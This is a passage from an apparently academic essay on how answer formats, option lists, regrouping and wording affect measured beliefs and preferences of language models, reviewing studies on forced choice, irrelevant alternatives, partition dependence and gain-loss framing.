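Each result combines ten wordings, so the shift is persistent. Question-relative belief doesn't explain it, because the free-text prompt still asked whether the model agreed. That is a coarser version of the four-option question, and under Hoek's rule a believer who agrees on the finer question must agree on the coarser one. A guesser could switch to disagreement if "disagree" and "strongly disagree" had split the vote, but split votes should sometimes produce switches to agreement too. The changes all run in one direction,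 so a habit of agreeing when given a list is a better explanation.

The same habit may explain an apparent change in ideology. Of the changes that affected the test's economic score, 67% for GPT-3.5 and 70% for Mistral were from left to right. Since every change was from agreement to disagreement, these percentages depend on how many of the affected propositions were worded so that agreeing was the left-wing answer.

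The free-text prompts changed the task as well as the format, because someone who writes an opinion piece may adopt a columnist's voice. Still, a model that reliably agrees with a proposition on a questionnaire and reliably argues against it in prose has mixed dispositions, and neither answer is obviously its real opinion.

### Ranking lives by forced choice

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that large models have coherent values and that forced choices can reveal them. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which state of the world the model preferred. They ended the prompt with an instruction to respond with only "A" or "B". They presented every pair in both orders and, in most experiments, ran each prompt ten times.

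They then fitted a utility to each outcome, treating it as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)]

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the means are equal, the probability is one half. The utilities fitted the choices of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.

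To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people, N, from each country X and fitted the curve

U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X

Two groups are worth the same to the model when their utilities are equal. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If asked directly, the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's.

The exchange rate says little about how strong a preference is. Suppose a is the same for two countries. Their utilities are equal when

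N_X / N_Y = exp[(b_Y − b_X) / a]

so a rate of ten to one requires b_Y − b_X = 2.3a. Take every σ as 1. If a is 1, the model chooses one life from Y over one from X 95% of the time. If a is 0.1, it does so 56% of the time. Both models have an exchange rate of ten to one, but the second hardly cares about nationality. It also hardly cares about numbers, since it would choose ten lives over one from the same country only 56% of the time.

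Khan and colleagues suspected that the ranking depended on the lack of a neutral answer. They took 11 countries from the exchange-rate study and had GPT-4o compare every possible pair three times in each direction. One version used a four-point scale, on which the model had to favour one country at least slightly. The other added a midpoint, "No preference".

On a four-point scale, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, as in the earlier study. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" every time, so all 11 countries had the same score. Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers are largely a response to the format and don't reveal stable preferences. Because they averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, they reproduced the general finding of unequal values but not the ten-to-one figure. They ran this comparison only on GPT-4o, and newer models may behave differently.

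### What a neutral answer can hide

A defender of forced choice can reply that a neutral option hides weak preferences. A traveller who slightly prefers window seats may say "no preference" when booking, and reveal the preference only by taking the window whenever the airline makes them choose.

Mazeika and colleagues have evidence that the rankings they measured aren't arbitrary. GPT-4o's rankings stayed similar when they changed the language, the wording or the option labels. They also asked questions without listing any options, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire. In their answers, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

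Mazeika and colleagues' method can also represent indifference. When GPT-4o had to choose between a car and $3,000, it answered "A" regardless of which option was listed first. It consistently chose the money when offered $10,000 and the car when offered $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as the model's way of expressing indifference, and averaging over the two orders turns it into a 50–50 preference. Across many models, this averaging made the fitted utilities more accurate at predicting choices not used in the fit.

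Letter bias can't explain the country ranking either, because Khan and colleagues also averaged over both directions. GPT-4o evidently had some consistent inclination that didn't show when the midpoint was available. The same inclination could produce both results if GPT-4o, like Jovićević's cautious believer, states a preference only when it's strong enough. The midpoint could also be a safe reply, since the model may have learned never to rank nationalities when it can avoid it.

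Making one option much better, for instance by having it save a hundred lives instead of one, would help to distinguish these explanations.

| Behind "no preference" | Forced choice, averaged over both orders | One option becomes much better |
|---|---|---|
| No preference | About 50–50 | Chooses the better option |
| Weak preference | Leans one way | Chooses the better option |
| Safe reply | Anything from 50–50 to a strong lean | May still say "no preference" |

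The uneven scores on the four-point scale are evidence against a complete lack of preference among the 11 countries. We can't tell from them whether GPT-4o chose the midpoint because its preference was weak or because the midpoint was a safe reply. In either case, it had some of the dispositions of someone who values these lives unequally but lacked others, including the disposition to say so when it had an alternative. That pattern doesn't justify the phrase "deeply ingrained biases", which Mazeika and colleagues use, or the claim that the model values all the lives equally.

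Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, studied neutral answers in 24 models. They ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, both by asking each model directly which of two values it preferred and by having it choose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas. The model had to pick a side in one version of each task, and could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" in the other.

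When models could answer neutrally about the values themselves, between 48% and 100% of their answers were neutral. Mahajan and colleagues dropped those answers, ranked the values by the remaining ones, and compared this ranking with the one from forced choices in the dilemmas. The rank correlation was generally higher than when models had to pick a side in both tasks. For Llama-3.1-405B, it rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

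This result gives each side of the dispute some support. Forced choices in the dilemmas were informative, since they largely agreed with the preferences that models gave when they were not forced to choose. But many of the forced answers about the values themselves had little to do with the choices in the dilemmas, and they had obscured the agreement between the other answers and those choices. Models most likely gave neutral answers to such comparisons because they had no preference or a very weak one.

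When models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. This doesn't show that their values and choices conflict, because some models were neutral so often that few decisions remained from which to rank 16 values. The Mistral-3-8B models, for example, were neutral in nearly every dilemma. "Depends" is a sensible answer to whether privacy matters more than truthfulness in general, but less so when a dilemma specifies the circumstances. A model that answers almost everything neutrally is probably giving a safe reply.

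If forced choices measure even weak preferences, improving an option should never make a model choose it less often. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (*Incoherent Values?*, 2026) tested this on statements from the *Utility Engineering* study. They wrote seven versions of each statement, from least to most worth choosing, and kept 100 sets that passed several checks by another model, GPT-5.5. The models then compared every version with 30 fixed statements, ten times in each order. A set passed the test if a better version never won a smaller share of its comparisons than a worse one.

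| Model | Series that passed, without reasoning | Series that passed, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, but the largest was less consistent than Mini in both conditions. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models' values are.

A single stray reply in 20 can make an otherwise rising series fail the test, while a statement that loses every comparison in all seven versions passes. The pass rates therefore don't show how large the reversals were, and Ajayi and colleagues also report measures of the overall trend. They offered no neutral option, so the reversals may have been concentrated in comparisons where the model would have declined to choose. If so, the forced choices would be unreliable mainly where the supposed preferences are weakest,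 but the defence of forced choice depends on their being informative in those cases.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Exchange rates and fitted utilities rest on the assumption that a preference between two outcomes does not depend on the list in which they appear. Economists call one version of this assumption independence of irrelevant alternatives. It holds if P(A)/P(B), the ratio of the probabilities of choosing A and B, stays the same whatever other options are on the list.

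For beliefs about mutually exclusive possibilities, this is the consistency rule for dropped options, provided that the model takes the omission to mean only that the dropped option is false. Dropping the correct answer is a special case because the question then falsely presupposes that one of the options is correct. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) found that removing the correct answer changed how models ranked the remaining options much more than removing a wrong one did.

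*Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026), a doctoral thesis on AI evaluation, gives an example from a survey question about how important family is in your life. When the options include "not at all important", a model gives 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". The table compares Johnson's figures after "not at all important" is removed with the figures expected if the ratios between the remaining options stayed the same, assuming the removed option had 2%.

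| | Full list | Constant ratios | Johnson's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very important | 84% | 85.7% | 75% |
| Not very important | 7% | 7.1% | 15% |
| Ratio | 12 to 1 | 12 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

A respondent could reasonably depart from constant ratios here. Once "not at all important" is removed, "not very important" is the lowest point on the scale and may gain its 2%. That would raise "not very important" to 9% and leave "very important" at 84%, so this shift doesn't explain Johnson's figures either.

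The figures are probably illustrative. Johnson writes that the model "might" give these probabilities and doesn't name the model, although 84% matches a result elsewhere in the thesis for PaLM-62b, a Google model from 2022. The change is also hard to explain, because Johnson scored each answer separately and rescaled the scores to add up to 100%. Dropping an answer can then only raise the others, so "very important" could not have fallen to 75% unless the prompt also included the list. Johnson does report that models repeatedly violated the condition, but this example can't show by how much.

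Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, asked models to classify short texts, such as messages to a bank, and measured the odds between the correct label and its strongest rival before and after adding a third label. The third label typically changed those odds by a factor of two to three for Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a small language model that had all the labels in its prompt. The odds changed by no more than about 3% for Kev-4B, which scored each label separately. This suggests that the odds shift because the model processes the labels together, although Qwen's accuracy with two labels was only 55%, close to chance.

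The main subject was Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for options and doesn't write text. Adding a label from an unrelated subject typically changed Jev's odds between the other labels by 22–26%, after correction for random variation, even though the new label received at most 0.1% of the probability.

Some violations of constant ratios are reasonable. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) gives the example of guessing a stranger's favourite pet, with "dog" and "cat" equally likely. If "feline" joins the list, constant ratios would give each word one third, so the chance of "dog" would fall just because cats now have two names. Leaving "dog" at one half and splitting the other half between "cat" and "feline" is more sensible. The new list isn't a partition, because two of its options name the same answer. When Rajput and colleagues added a paraphrase of the wrong label, Jev's probability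 for the correct label fell only from 0.656 to 0.640, close to the sensible result of no change, whereas constant ratios predicted about 0.49.

No such excuse is available when the new option is plainly worse than the others. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models, none of them using reasoning, to choose between two investments with different returns and risks. They then added a third with a lower return and a higher risk than either. They measured stability with the index

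I = 2 / (1 + e^|D|)

where D is the change in the log-odds between the original two investments. An index of 1 means no change. Average scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.503. On a single menu, 0.503 would mean that the odds had changed by a factor of three, and 0.122 by a factor of 15.

Indecisive models score better on the index. An extra percentage point of return moved Gemma's log-odds by 1.48 and Llama's by only 0.04. Dividing each model's shift by its sensitivity to returns gives a rough equivalent of about 1.8 percentage points of return for Gemma and 4.1 for Llama. On that measure, Llama was less stable than Gemma, even though it had the best score on the index.

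The models still ranked the investments consistently. They always preferred an investment with a higher return and lower risk, and their choices seldom formed cycles. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not, so an irrelevant option changes the choice only when the model is nearly indifferent. They read exact probabilities from the open models and corrected for position, so random sampling can't explain the shift. A change of question can't explain it either, because the third investment gives no information about which of the other two is better.

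This makes it hard to infer strength of preference from two-option questions. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) used answers to two-option questions to predict the probabilities that two classification models would give to the correct option on longer lists. The predictions were wrong by 9 to 23 percentage points on average.

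## How the possibilities are grouped

A tester can change how the options group the possibilities without removing any, for instance by merging "rain" and "snow" into one option in a question about the weather. The merged option should then get the sum of the two probabilities. People's estimates often fail this test. Psychologists have two main explanations, and predictions about language models follow from both.

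### Support theory and equal shares

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description A has a degree of support s(A), which reflects the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

If A₁ and A₂ are the two ways in which A can come about, then

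s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Suppose a patient has exactly one of three illnesses. Each illness has a support of 1 when a doctor names it, but "one of the others" has a support of only 1.5, because the phrase brings less to mind than the two names would. Each illness then gets a probability of 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4, and "one of the others" gets 0.6. An illness and its alternative add up to 1, as they should, but the three illnesses add up to 1.2. Tversky and Koehler found both patterns in people's judgments. They use the term subadditivity for cases where people give the whole a lower probability than the sum of its parts.

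People sometimes judge "A or B" to be less likely than A alone. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (Busemeyer, Franco and Pothos, 2018) reviews an experiment in which people read about Linda, a liberal philosophy student. On average they gave a probability of 0.83 that she is a feminist, 0.26 that she is a bank teller, and 0.60 that she is a feminist or a bank teller. To be consistent with the first estimate, the last would have to be at least 0.83. It lies between the estimates for the two parts, as an average would.

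The second explanation concerns the number of categories. In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) found that people's estimates move towards giving every event the question lists the same probability, however many there are. They suggest that people start from equal probabilities and then adjust too little for what they know. Psychologists call this effect partition dependence.

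The wording of a question can by itself suggest how many possibilities there are. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two, and dividing the probability equally gives Sunday one half, while "Will the hottest day next week be Sunday?" suggests seven and gives it one seventh. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated a 2003 study by Fox and Rottenstreich that used such pairs of questions, this time with 603 Americans. The median estimate for Sunday was 23.75% with the first wording and 15% with the second. When participants read part of a recommendation letter and estimated a job applicant's chances, the median was 70% with wording that suggested two possibilities and 50% with wording that suggested ten. The effects were mostly weaker than in 2003.

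In the original study, the wording also changed how many people accepted a bet on a share price. Ding and Feldman found no such effect: 21.0% of one group and 23.8% of the other accepted. Their participants' estimates for a similar share-price question hardly differed either, so this result doesn't show that the pull affects estimates but not actions.

A formula in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* combines support with equal shares. In a simple version, the judged probability of an event in a list of n is

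P = λ · (1/n) + (1 − λ) · p

where p is the probability that the evidence supports and λ is the strength of the pull. If the evidence gives Sunday one seventh, a judgment of 23.75% in a two-way question corresponds to a λ of about 0.26.

Nobody appears to have tested this pull directly in language models, either by giving a model both Sunday questions or by checking whether regrouping a list moves the model's estimates towards equal shares. But several studies have regrouped the options for other reasons, and the formula makes predictions about their results.

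### Merged options in the d3 models

In the largest of these studies, which includes the guitar question, Noh and colleagues tested d3-lite and the rest of its family, five small vision models with 0.85 to 26 billion parameters. These models are designed to output option probabilities rather than text, so the results may not apply to large chat models.

The test set had 1,050 questions from seven benchmarks, each with three to six options. One question was how many curtains are in a picture, with the options 2, 0, 3 and 1. The researchers asked each question with its options in three orders. They then merged a random pair of options into one, doing this twice with different pairs ("2 or 1", "3 or 1"), and finally divided the whole list into groups ("0 or 3", "2 or 1"). They chose the groups without looking at the correct answer. This produced 3,427 merged options.

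Write P(ω) for the model's probability of option ω in the original question, averaged over the three orders, and p_f(B) for its probability of the group B in a regrouped question f. The partition violation is

V(f) = ½ Σ_B |p_f(B) − Σ_{ω in B} P(ω)|

The violation is the amount of probability that would have to move to make the two sets of answers agree. In the guitar question, d3-lite gave "upper left" 0.98. If it gave the other two options 0.01 each, then "upper left or bottom right" should have had 0.99 and "center" 0.01, but d3-lite gave them 0.31 and 0.69. The violation is therefore ½(0.68 + 0.68) = 0.68, or 68 points.

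The merged question is coarser than the original, so choosing "center" violates Hoek's requirement that anyone who believes an answer also believes its parts. The choice isn't a best guess either, and only Yalcin's bare definition allows it.

The average merged option got 11.5 points less than the sum of its members, and 31% of merged options got at least 5 points less than their most probable member alone. The average shortfall was similar on questions that d3-lite had originally answered correctly (11.0 points) and on the others (12.2 points). The order of the options does not explain the violation, since changes of order alone would have produced about 3 points and the researchers measured 14.8.

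| Model | Parameters | Average shortfall | Partition violation | Violation after training on regrouped questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d3-lite | 0.85 billion | 11.5 | 14.8 | 5.8 |
| d3-nano | 2.2 billion | 9.0 | 14.3 | 5.7 |
| d3-mini | 4.5 billion | 9.3 | 16.4 | 4.6 |
| d3-flash | 8.4 billion | 8.7 | 15.0 | 4.8 |
| d3 | 26 billion | 5.4 | 10.2 | 4.1 |

The largest model did best, but the violation didn't fall steadily with size.

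A pull towards equal shares would also produce a shortfall, but a smaller one. When a tester merges two of four options, the pair's equal share falls from one half to one third. The formula then predicts a shortfall of λ/6, so a shortfall of 11.5 points would require a λ of about 0.7. With a pull that strong, no option in the original list could get more than 48%. However, d3-lite gave its leading option 64% on average. In the guitar question, the merged option's equal share was one half, and its probability fell well below that.

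### Evasive answers and averages

Someone who says that a guitar is "at the upper left or the bottom right" suggests that they don't know which. Perhaps the models avoid merged options because such answers sound evasive. If so, d3-lite's numbers measure how suitable each option is as a reply, not how likely it is to be true, and a low number for the merged option is not evidence of where the model places the guitar.

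Other wordings made little difference. When Noh and colleagues replaced "X or Y" with "either X or Y", "one of: X, Y" or "any of the following: X; Y", d3-lite's violation stayed between 14.1 and 15.1 points. It rose to 17.9 with "X / Y", which contains no "or". But all of these wordings list two alternatives, so they may all sound evasive. A broader description such as "left half" would be a better test, which they leave to future work.

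If evasiveness were the whole explanation, we would expect a roughly constant penalty for merged options. Noh and colleagues measured each merged option's odds relative to the unmerged options, then compared them with several predictions based on the odds of its members. For d3-lite, the sum of the members' odds, which consistency requires, was typically off by a factor of about three. The geometric mean was the best predictor, off by a factor of about 1.7. The arithmetic mean of two members' odds is half their sum, so it amounts to a constant penalty. It came second on d3-lite, close behind the geometric mean on the next two models, and first on d3-flash. These comparisons therefore don't rule out a constant penalty in the larger models.

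Individual cases are harder to explain that way. In the guitar question, the merged option's odds should have been at least 49 to 1 but were about 0.45 to 1, less than a hundredth of the consistent figure. The averaging explanation predicts the largest losses when, as here, the tester merges a very likely option with a very unlikely one. In a question about the number of televisions on a wall, for example, the model gave "1" a probability of 0.93, "3" 0.01 and the other two options 0.06 together. The odds of "1" and "3" against those two were about 15.5 and 0.17. Consistent odds for "1 or 3" would be the sum, 15.7, while the geometric mean is 1.6. The actual odds were 0.75. Taking the geometric mean of the odds is the same as averaging the scores from which the model computes its probabilities, so d3-lite may be scoring the phrase by how well its parts fit the picture on average. Both questions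 show the effect more strikingly than a typical question would.

Results from Qwen3-VL-2B, a different model that writes text, provide some support for the evasion reading. Noh and colleagues told it to copy out one of the listed options. It gave 93% of its probability to the listed options in the original questions but only 64% when two of them were merged, and it often wrote a single member of the merged pair instead, such as "8" when the list offered "5 or 8". Such a reply is compatible with the merged option but answers a finer question. A tester who discards these replies could mistake a failure to follow the instruction for a failure of belief. This explanation doesn't apply to d3-lite, which can't write a finer answer and gave most of its probability to "center", an answer incompatible with its original choice.

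### Training on regrouped questions

Ordinary training on correct answers raised d3-lite's accuracy from 60.8% to 66.6%, but it also raised the violation from 14.8 to 19.3, because the model became more confident about each question separately. Asking one yes/no question per option lowered the violation only to 11.6.

Noh and colleagues then trained the models on regrouped questions with a shared target. The target for the original options combined the model's own probabilities, weighted 0.7, with the correct answer, weighted 0.3. A merged option's target was the sum of its members' targets. This training reduced d3-lite's violation to 5.8 points without making it less confident, and accuracy rose at every model size. The improvement carried over to the wordings "either", "one of" and "any of", which the training had not used, but less well to the slash.

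A training variant that left out the correct answers worked just as well for consistency, with a violation of 5.5. This variant told the model nothing new about the pictures and only trained it to give its existing answers in another grouping. The case therefore resembles one of Elga and Rayo's access tables, because the model could use information when the options were separate but not when they were merged. But the training may only have taught the model how to read a list inside an option. A row for "merged options" would be justified if it also predicted how the model answers the same coarser question in other forms, such as whether the guitar is away from the center. So far, the results show that these models fail to add up the separate options, and give no reason to credit them with a second belief about the guitar.

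Models that write text are even less consistent, but for a different reason. Noh and colleagues read the probabilities of option letters from Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and found violations of 21.7 to 23.8 points. Most of this came from sensitivity to the order of the options. After accounting for order, violations of about 7 points remained for the 2-billion-parameter model and about 10 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

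### Yes/no questions that add up to 1.14 or 0.71

Removing the list of options stops a merged option from competing with a simpler one. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, did this with 160 texts, each of which had exactly one of three labels. For most texts, the task was to say whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For the rest, it was to say whether a medical study's answer to its question was affirmative, negative or inconclusive. For each label X, they asked in separate requests whether the label was X, whether it was not X, and whether it was one of the other two.

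They compared Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, with the language model Qwen3.8-27B, whose answers they measured by the probability of "yes" or "no" as its first token.

| Average | Consistent value | Jev | Qwen, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the three labels | 1 | 1.14 | 0.71 |
| "X" plus "one of the other two" | 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| "X" plus "not X" | 1 | 1.05 | 0.74 |
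| "Y or Z" minus the sum of Y and Z | 0 | −0.14 | −0.04 |

Jev gave "Y or Z" 14 points less than the sum of its ratings for Y and Z, even though replying "yes" to "Is it true that the label is either Y or Z?" isn't evasive. The gap arises partly because Jev overrated the single labels and partly because it underrated the disjunctions. Jev seldom rated "Y or Z" clearly below Y. In 8.4% of checks, it rated a label more than 5 points above a description that included that label. These checks also covered the less probable label in each pair and descriptions such as "not X", so the figure isn't directly comparable with d3-lite's 31%.

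Qwen's total of 0.71 comes largely from a tendency to answer no. It rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. On the sentence-pair texts, for instance, it gave "the label is entailment" an average of 0.11 and "the label is not entailment" only 0.42. But when Li and colleagues asked the same model to state its probabilities, "X" and "not X" added up to 1.05. One total is below 1 and the other is above it, so neither can simply reflect the model's beliefs about the labels.

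Jev's 1.14 is more interesting, because its three single-label answers exceeded 1 on 159 of the 160 texts, as support theory would lead one to expect. Repeating the questions and averaging the answers hardly changed Jev's inconsistency. At least two other accounts also predict a total above 1. In *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), Costello and Watts suppose that people estimate a probability by counting remembered cases, and misread each case with a chance of d. An event with probability p then gets an average estimate of

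p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = p + d(1 − 2p)

This moves every estimate towards one half. For two exhaustive possibilities the movements cancel and the total stays at 1. For n possibilities the total is

1 + (n − 2)d

With n = 3, Jev's total implies a d of 0.14. Fox and Clemen's pull gives the same result, with λ = 2d = 0.28, if each yes/no question suggests two possibilities with a share of one half each. Of these results, this one comes closest to showing partition dependence in a model.

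All three accounts predict that the probabilities of "X" and its alternative add up to 1. They did when the alternative was worded as "one of the other two" but not when it was worded as "not X". Most of the discrepancy came from the sentence-pair texts. On the medical texts, the probabilities of "X" and "not X" added up to about 1.02. Support theory also predicts that naming the alternatives makes them seem more probable, but both models gave "Y or Z" a lower probability than "not X", by 5 points for Jev and 6 for Qwen. A fixed pull towards the middle, with some added bias towards yes, fits Jev's answers better. Random misreading is a less plausible source of this pull, since Jev's answers to identical requests differed by only about 1 point.

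The study used one wording for each kind of question. Li and colleagues report that an earlier audit found that a paraphrase changed Jev's answers about as much as a negation did, so some of these gaps may come from the wording.

Similar patterns had appeared in earlier language models. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), Zhu and Griffiths found that models broke several rules of probability in ways that resembled human errors. The models' repeated estimates also varied most in the middle of the scale, as they would if each estimate came from a small sample of imagined cases. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), Jhang notes that the inconsistency was smaller in larger models, and cites a later comparison in which GPT-5 made such errors in 18.8% of its judgments and people in 58.5% of theirs.

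### The law of total probability in frontier models

To test current frontier models, Potash used a rule that connects a question with a finer one. If exactly one of the possibilities z is true, then

P(X) = Σ_z P(z) · P(X | z)

In one item, three news sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Each source is either careful or careless, and the prompt gives its record. The model has to estimate the chance that the plant will close, the chance that one source, a gazette, is careful, and the chance of closure if the gazette is careful and if it is careless. The correct values are 0.307 for closure, 0.258 for a careful gazette, 0.114 for closure if the gazette is careful, and 0.374 for closure if it is careless. These values are consistent, since 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

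Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation, so no model could adjust its answers to fit one another. The items included fault diagnoses and claims made up of several linked statements about invented people and firms. Some versions gave every number, and others used words such as "usually". Potash measured the gap, in log-odds, between a model's direct answer and the value computed from its answers about the parts. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Some items appeared in three wordings, which allowed Potash to correct for noise from rewording and estimate the gap that persists across wordings.

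| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap (95% interval) | Average error of direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.41 |
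| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.50 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were nearly consistent, with direct answers that differed from the computed values by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap for different reasons. GLM's answers mostly scattered around consistent values as the wording changed, so averaging across wordings would reduce its gap, but much of Gemini's inconsistency remained in every wording. DeepSeek's persistent gap is larger than its average gap because the persistent measure gives large gaps more weight, and DeepSeek was almost exact on most items but far off on a few.

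The gaps appeared where the calculation was hard. When fault diagnoses and news reports gave every number, no model's average gap exceeded 0.06. Fault diagnoses described in words were also easy for most models, but linked claims described in words produced gaps of 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Longer reasoning didn't reduce the gaps, either across models or across different wordings of the same question.

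Larger gaps went with larger errors in every model, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. Some correlation is unavoidable, because when two estimates of the same probability disagree, at least one must be wrong. The gap is still a useful warning sign because a tester can measure it without knowing the truth, but it doesn't show which estimate to trust. Where the gap was above 0.5, the value computed from the parts was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini and 28% for Haiku.

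A mistake in combining probabilities explains the gap more simply than question-relative belief does. Question-relative belief could explain a persistent gap if a model had one settled view about the plant's closure and another about closure and the gazette together, but these models had no earlier views about the plants, which were invented. They worked out each answer from the records they were given, and they failed mainly when there was more to work out. Hoek's rule about parts is also least convincing in such cases, as it was for Chip's prime number, because connecting the answers requires calculation.

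In two cases, a model seemed to answer a similar question instead of the one asked. One item described batteries from two production lines, with a different share of each line charged slowly. It asked how likely a battery would be to keep its capacity if a technician imposed slow charging regardless of the line. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, which is exactly the share of batteries that kept their capacity among those that had been charged slowly. Its own answers about the two lines implied the correct figure, 0.605. GLM made the same kind of mistake about fast charging. Both models had the information for the right answer, and each made this mistake only once.

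### Regrouping that should change the answer

The clearest evidence for question-relative belief would be a choice that changes with how the possibilities are grouped while the probabilities stay consistent. In Holguín's example, James Bond's pursuers say London when asked which city he is in and Germany when asked which country.

None of these studies counted such switches, and many would not appear in a model that fails to add the probabilities of merged options. If d3-lite gave the merged German cities the average of their probabilities instead of the sum, it would keep choosing London. A tester might mistake this for a firm belief when the model had only undervalued the merged option. The failures in d3-lite, Qwen and the less consistent models in Potash are changes in the probabilities themselves, which Holguín's account holds fixed.

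People's pull towards equal shares fits a looser version of the idea, in which a question influences which possibilities someone considers and how much weight they give each one. Jev's answers to yes/no questions may fit it too, though a general pull towards the middle would also explain them. To tell the two explanations apart, a tester could ask for the same event's probability in lists of two, three and six categories. A pull towards the middle would always be towards one half, while a pull towards equal shares would lower the event's probability as the list grew. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 are better models for finding a switch in choices like the one from London to Germany. Their probabilities hardly depend on how the question divides the possibilities, so a switch would be easier to interpret.

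## Wording, implied stance and premises

Merging two answer options makes a question coarser, but other changes keep every possible answer and alter only the wording. For example, a programmer can ask "Which release has the bug?" or "The bug is in release 3, isn't it?", and a doctor can quote a treatment's success rate or its failure rate. Averaging a model's answers over paraphrases won't remove the effect of a hint that all the paraphrases share.

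Before drawing any conclusion about a model's beliefs, a tester has to find out what the wording did.

| What the wording may do | How a tester could tell |
|---|---|
| Raise a different question | The model gives the same answer when another prompt spells out that question's possible answers |
| Supply evidence | The answer follows what the wording implies about the facts, and stops moving once the prompt gives those facts in full |
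| Show what the user wants to hear | The effect weakens when the prompt attributes the words to someone other than the user |
| Cue a word | The answer moves towards a word even when the sentence around it points the other way |

### The disease problem

In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes for responding to a disease that threatened 600 lives. In one version, the first programme saves 200 people for certain, and the second has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. In the other version, 400 people die for certain under the first programme, and under the second there is a one-in-three chance that nobody dies and a two-in-three chance that all 600 die. Most people chose the sure programme in the first version and the gamble in the second. This is the classic gain-loss framing effect, and it looks irrational because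 the two versions seem to describe the same outcomes.

Critics object that the two wordings may not be equivalent, since readers can take the figures to mean "at least", as with the surgeon's "90 survive" in the first section. A reader who takes "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200" expects the sure programme to save between 200 and 600 people. The gamble saves 200 on average, so this reader should choose the sure programme. A reader who takes "400 people will die" to mean "at least 400" expects the sure programme to save at most 200, and should gamble.

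The versions might also differ in topic, even with exact numbers. In *The Logic of Framing Effects* (2023), the philosophers Francesco Berto and Aybüke Özgün make belief depend on subject matter and on which beliefs are active in working memory. A sentence about rescue and a sentence about death could then activate different beliefs. Yalcin's and Hoek's accounts can't explain this difference, because the partition is the same for both sentences. In Berto and Özgün's approach, a sentence and its negation share a topic, so testers can rule out topic as the reason when a model's answer changes between "it will work" and "it will not work".

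In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave six models that answered without reasoning a version of the disease problem and similar choices about a reserve fund, storm damage and a wildfire. They worded every topic both as a gain and as a loss. In some runs, the models could first read two, three or four of seven cards about the options, covering topics such as cost, timing and the worst case. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option under the gain wording than under the loss wording.

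| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Without cards, every model showed the human pattern, but the size of the gap depended on the wording. Across three phrasings of the same scenarios, it varied by 7 points in the steadiest model and 50 points in the least steady.

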